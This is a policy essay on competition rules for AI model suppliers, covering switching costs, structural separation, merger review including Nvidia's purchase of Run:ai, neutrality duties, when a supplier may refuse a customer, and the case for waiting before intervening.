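Compute subsidies and quality competition can make products more accurate, which is the kind of safety customers pay for. Neither gives firms a reason to protect people who aren't their customers, and extra fine-tuning can weaken an AI model's safeguards. The economic model assumes a fixed number of firms, so it can't show whether lower profits would drive some of them out.

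### Making it easier to switch

Interoperability means that a customer can combine or replace products from different suppliers without rebuilding everything. It limits markups without a regulator setting prices. The developer in the earlier example sold at a loss to win customers and later charged 33.54 dollars. If common formats cut the cost of switching to a 20-dollar rival to 5 dollars, that developer could charge at most 25 dollars.

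From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out. Meyers and Bourreau (2025) support the ban in *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?* and suggest that the industry find a way for users to carry their history from one AI service to another. A banned fee is easy to spot on a bill, but checking that exported data work elsewhere takes regular testing, and a compulsory format can hold back new designs.

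Easier switching gives providers more reason to invest in safety that customers can see, because customers can leave after a failure. But portable histories contain private information that could leak during the transfer, and a company that has tested its safeguards with one model has to test them again when it switches to another.

### Separating the layers

A government could forbid one company from owning both a model and the applications built on it. That would remove the reason to shut out rival applications, but could bring back the second markup. Suppose an integrated monopoly developer has excluded the only rival application maker. Splitting off the developer's own application would leave two independent application makers, and the result would depend on how the developer sells to them.

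| Structure | Safety | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated, rival shut out | 26.7 | 73.33 | 1,422 |
| Separate, with a price per unit | 16 | 84 | 512 |
| Separate, with secret contracts and access fees | 22.9 | 54.29 | 2,351 |

Safety is lower in both separated cases because the developer no longer receives the whole gain from improving its model. Users still do best with secret contracts, since the developer can't commit to limiting its sales. A regulator considering a breakup would therefore need to predict what contracts the separated firms would sign.

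Separation is fairly easy to monitor, because checking who owns a company is simpler than checking the speed of millions of requests. The regulator would still have to watch for exclusive contracts and large shareholdings that recreate the old incentives. The bigger drawback is losing the savings from running the layers together. Google's chip unit, for example, would become one more supplier with its own markup. Besanson treats separation as a last resort for this reason.

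### Merger review and the Run:ai case

Blocking a merger is easier than undoing one. Regulators reviewing a merger can also weigh the merged firm's lower prices and greater safety against the danger to its rivals. The European Commission's draft merger guidelines make such benefits a central part of the assessment, according to lawyers writing in Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*. The final version is due by the end of 2026 (Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*). But regulators reviewing mergers look mainly at customers and competition, so they would probably give little weight to the harm that higher sales cause outsiders.

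An authority also needs the power to review the deal. A merger meets the main EU test for review when the companies have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion and at least two of them each have EU sales above €250 million. An AI startup can be very valuable but have low sales, so a deal to buy one can fall below the threshold, as Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai did.

Italy's competition authority can call in some smaller deals for review. It did so with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, then asked the European Commission to take over the review under Article 22 of the EU merger regulation. The Commission agreed on October 31, 2024, and approved the purchase without conditions that December. The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, had asked for an in-depth investigation. In *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition*, it called Run:ai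 a way for Nvidia to reinforce its dominance.

Although it had won approval, Nvidia asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision to take the case. A notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows that Nvidia relies on the *Illumina* judgment of September 2024. In that case, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission can't review a deal at the request of a country that has no power to review it under its own law. Italy had such a power, but Nvidia calls it "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary" (Silicon UK's *Nvidia Sues EU For Investigating Run:ai Acquisition*).

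The court held a two-day hearing in March (MLex, *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week*, 2026), and its judgment is due on December 16, 2026. The ruling won't affect Nvidia's ownership of Run:ai. But a win for Nvidia could further limit the Commission's power over small deals, as Foo Yun Chee reported for Reuters, and it may matter for the Hugging Face purchase.

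A threshold based on the price of a deal would be more predictable than a power to call deals in for review. The United States relies mainly on such a test, and Germany and Austria have one too. A price threshold would cover more deals that do no harm, which takes up companies' and officials' time, but it would reliably catch purchases of expensive startups with low sales.

### Duties to treat customers alike

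A neutrality rule regulates how a supplier treats its customers without restricting ownership. Ramzanali and Rajan, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, drafted a law modeled on American telephone regulation. It would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similar customers in price, speed, reliability and access to model versions. It would also bar suppliers from favoring their affiliates when computing is scarce, penalizing customers for using several models, or using a customer's private business information to compete with that customer.

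The clause on scarce computing responds to a documented case. Ramzanali and Rajan report that the FTC found a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for leading chips to serve its partner, a model developer.

*The Inference Bottleneck*, a policy essay by Besanson and Marcelo Celani with the same title as Besanson's model, makes another proposal, called Neutral Inference. It would require equal service quality, records of how AI assistants choose among outside tools, and fair terms for similar buyers. An auditor would flag a supplier if, over seven days and without a documented reason, its slowest responses or rates of refused requests were more than 15% worse for outside customers than for its own applications. For example, if the slowest 1% of responses took five seconds in the supplier's own application, they could take up to 5.75 seconds for outside customers before the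 auditor flagged the gap. Fines would depend on the supplier's inference revenue.

The proposals also differ in whom they cover. Neutral Inference applies only to suppliers that many firms depend on and that compete with their own customers. The Vanderbilt draft sets no minimum firm size, so a five-person startup covered by it would have the same duties as Google. Its definition of a foundation model could include almost any software that uses statistics to turn inputs into outputs.

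Besanson's later paper sets numerical triggers, including a measured quality gap above 0.1, and says that Google and OpenAI meet all of them. But the quality gaps it reports for the two companies are figures from its model, not measurements, so they don't meet the requirement for a measured gap.

Neither proposal does much about stacked markups. A monopolist that charges every application maker 60 dollars complies with an equal-price rule. An integrated developer can comply by charging its own application 60 dollars too, because the money stays inside the company and each unit still costs it 20.

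Requiring equal service has more effect, but it may do little for rivals. In the earlier baseline case, the developer chose a quality of 0.30 for itself and 0.17 for its rivals. If it must choose one level for everyone and market shares stay the same, the same formulas give 0.18. Nearly all of the gap closes because the developer's own application gets worse. Besanson suggests a tolerance of 0.10 to 0.15 because strict equality would reduce investment. He assumes that lost innovation would offset 10–20% of the benefits.

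### The duty to serve and the need to refuse

A duty to serve can prevent a supplier from cutting off a rival such as Windsurf, but also from turning away a dangerous customer. Suppose an unknown company asks for a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and that serving an honest customer creates $1 million of value while serving an attacker causes $500 million of harm. Refusing is better if the chance that the company is an attacker exceeds about 0.2%.

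A responsible supplier would therefore refuse some customers who are 99% likely to be honest. A rule that allowed refusal only when misuse was more likely than not would force it to serve them. But a rule that allowed refusal at a 0.2% chance of misuse would let it reject almost any competitor, since few companies could prove their risk was lower.

| Source | When the supplier may refuse or restrict access | Main weakness |
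|---|---|---|
| Ramzanali and Rajan | Foreign adversaries, sanctioned companies, listed security risks and legal obligations | Unclear wording on misuse |
| Besanson and Celani | When objective differences in risk explain the treatment | No standard of proof |
| Besanson | To prevent abuse, or to restrict a strong model under published conditions | No need to show that the restriction reduces harm |

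The Vanderbilt draft says that nothing in it requires a supplier to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". This clause excuses a supplier from preventing misuse but doesn't expressly let it refuse a suspected attacker. The omission is probably a drafting mistake, because Ramzanali and Rajan say elsewhere that they want an exception for misuse. A supplier could still refuse suspected attackers by arguing that an attacker and an honest company are not similar customers, but it would risk a lawsuit each time.

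The draft also covers "version availability", so Anthropic would have had to show that releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners was reasonable. Besanson's exception fits that case better, because it presumes that a restriction is legitimate if it meets his three conditions on purpose, access and wider release. An appendix adds that a restriction is worthwhile only if it prevents enough damage. The three conditions don't require evidence of that, so a developer could meet all of them with a restriction that protects nobody.

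The conflict would be smaller if a supplier could suspend a customer at once but had to justify the decision to an independent body within days. Besanson and Celani call for fast dispute resolution. The independent body could also compare how often a supplier refused different kinds of customers. If it refused 20% of competing application makers but only 2% of other companies with similar safeguards, safety would be a poor explanation for the difference. Minimum safety standards for customers would also help, because the supplier could point to a rule it hadn't written. This system would need reviewers with technical skill and access to confidential evidence, and an honest startup could still lose customers while it waited for a decision.

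### What the law requires now

American antitrust law gives a rejected customer little help. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a law firm complained that Verizon had given rival telephone companies poor access to its network. The Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claim, even though telecommunications law required Verizon to share the network. The Court reasoned that forced sharing can discourage investment and that courts are poorly suited to setting prices and terms.

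The Court left a narrow exception based on *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three ski mountains ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of a fourth. Windsurf's case looks somewhat similar, since Anthropic ended sales it had chosen to make. But Windsurf would also have had to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power, and a 40% share of business spending on models is less than courts usually require. It would then have had to rebut Anthropic's explanation that capacity was short. A margin-squeeze claim would face a further obstacle, because the Court ruled in *linkLine* (2009) that a firm with no duty to supply a rival doesn't have to leave that rival a profitable margin.

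Ramzanali and Rajan therefore prefer a new law to lawsuits. They think the FTC could try to write a neutrality rule under its existing powers, but expect companies to challenge it in court. However, a neutrality law with weak enforcement could leave customers with less protection than before, because in *Trinko* the existence of a telecommunications regulator counted against the antitrust claim.

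The EU can order a dominant company to restore access while an investigation continues, as it did with WhatsApp. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court ruled that refusing to connect an outside app can be illegal even if the app would be viable without the connection. The court allowed refusal when a connection would endanger the platform's security. That exception protects the platform and its users, so it may not cover a refusal meant to prevent attacks on other people.

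The Digital Markets Act bans some forms of self-preferencing by designated "gatekeepers" without requiring proof of harm. When the EU adopted it in 2022, it covered cloud computing and virtual assistants but didn't list foundation models as a separate service. National authorities can also act. France's long-running investigation of Nvidia was almost complete in July, according to *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026).

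The Law360 headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* sums up the European view in September 2026. The claim is plausible for failures that drive customers away, but much less so for harm to people who aren't customers. At the same time, a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about joint safety work before deciding whether it was a problem.

### The case for waiting

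In a report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, Meyers and Bourreau argue that authorities should be cautious about acting before harm occurs. Amazon, Microsoft, and French and Belgian regulators supported or contributed to the project, though none is responsible for its conclusions.

Their case rests on their finding that the industry is unsettled, with low barriers to entry, heavy investment by large and small companies, and great uncertainty about which products will succeed. They see little evidence that developers open their models early and close them later. Some conduct that looks like exclusion can also help users. An integrated company may introduce people to a useful new service by promoting it, and large discounts may be a sign of competition. A general ban would stop useful conduct along with harmful conduct, so they prefer to judge each case on its facts.

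Meyers and Bourreau want close scrutiny of chip makers' business practices and of exclusivity clauses in partnerships between cloud companies and AI startups. But they think it is too early for broad intervention in chip design, where they expected Nvidia to face stronger challengers.

Later events support part of this argument. Google's chip shipments have grown quickly, and more developers now offer the best available models. But Meyers and Bourreau also wrote in July 2025 that the problems authorities had identified had not yet occurred. Anthropic had already cut off most of Windsurf's access a month earlier, and Meta later shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when the concern is the number of competing models than when it is access to a particular supplier.

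Waiting also relies on authorities being able to repair the damage afterwards. Besanson puts the length of an antitrust case at 5–10 years, while Windsurf had less than a week to replace its main model. A government that isn't ready to impose neutrality could still require large suppliers to keep records of service quality and of the customers they refuse. Suppliers already collect much of this information to run their services, and investigators would later need it to distinguish an attempt to exclude a rival from a capacity shortage or a safety decision.
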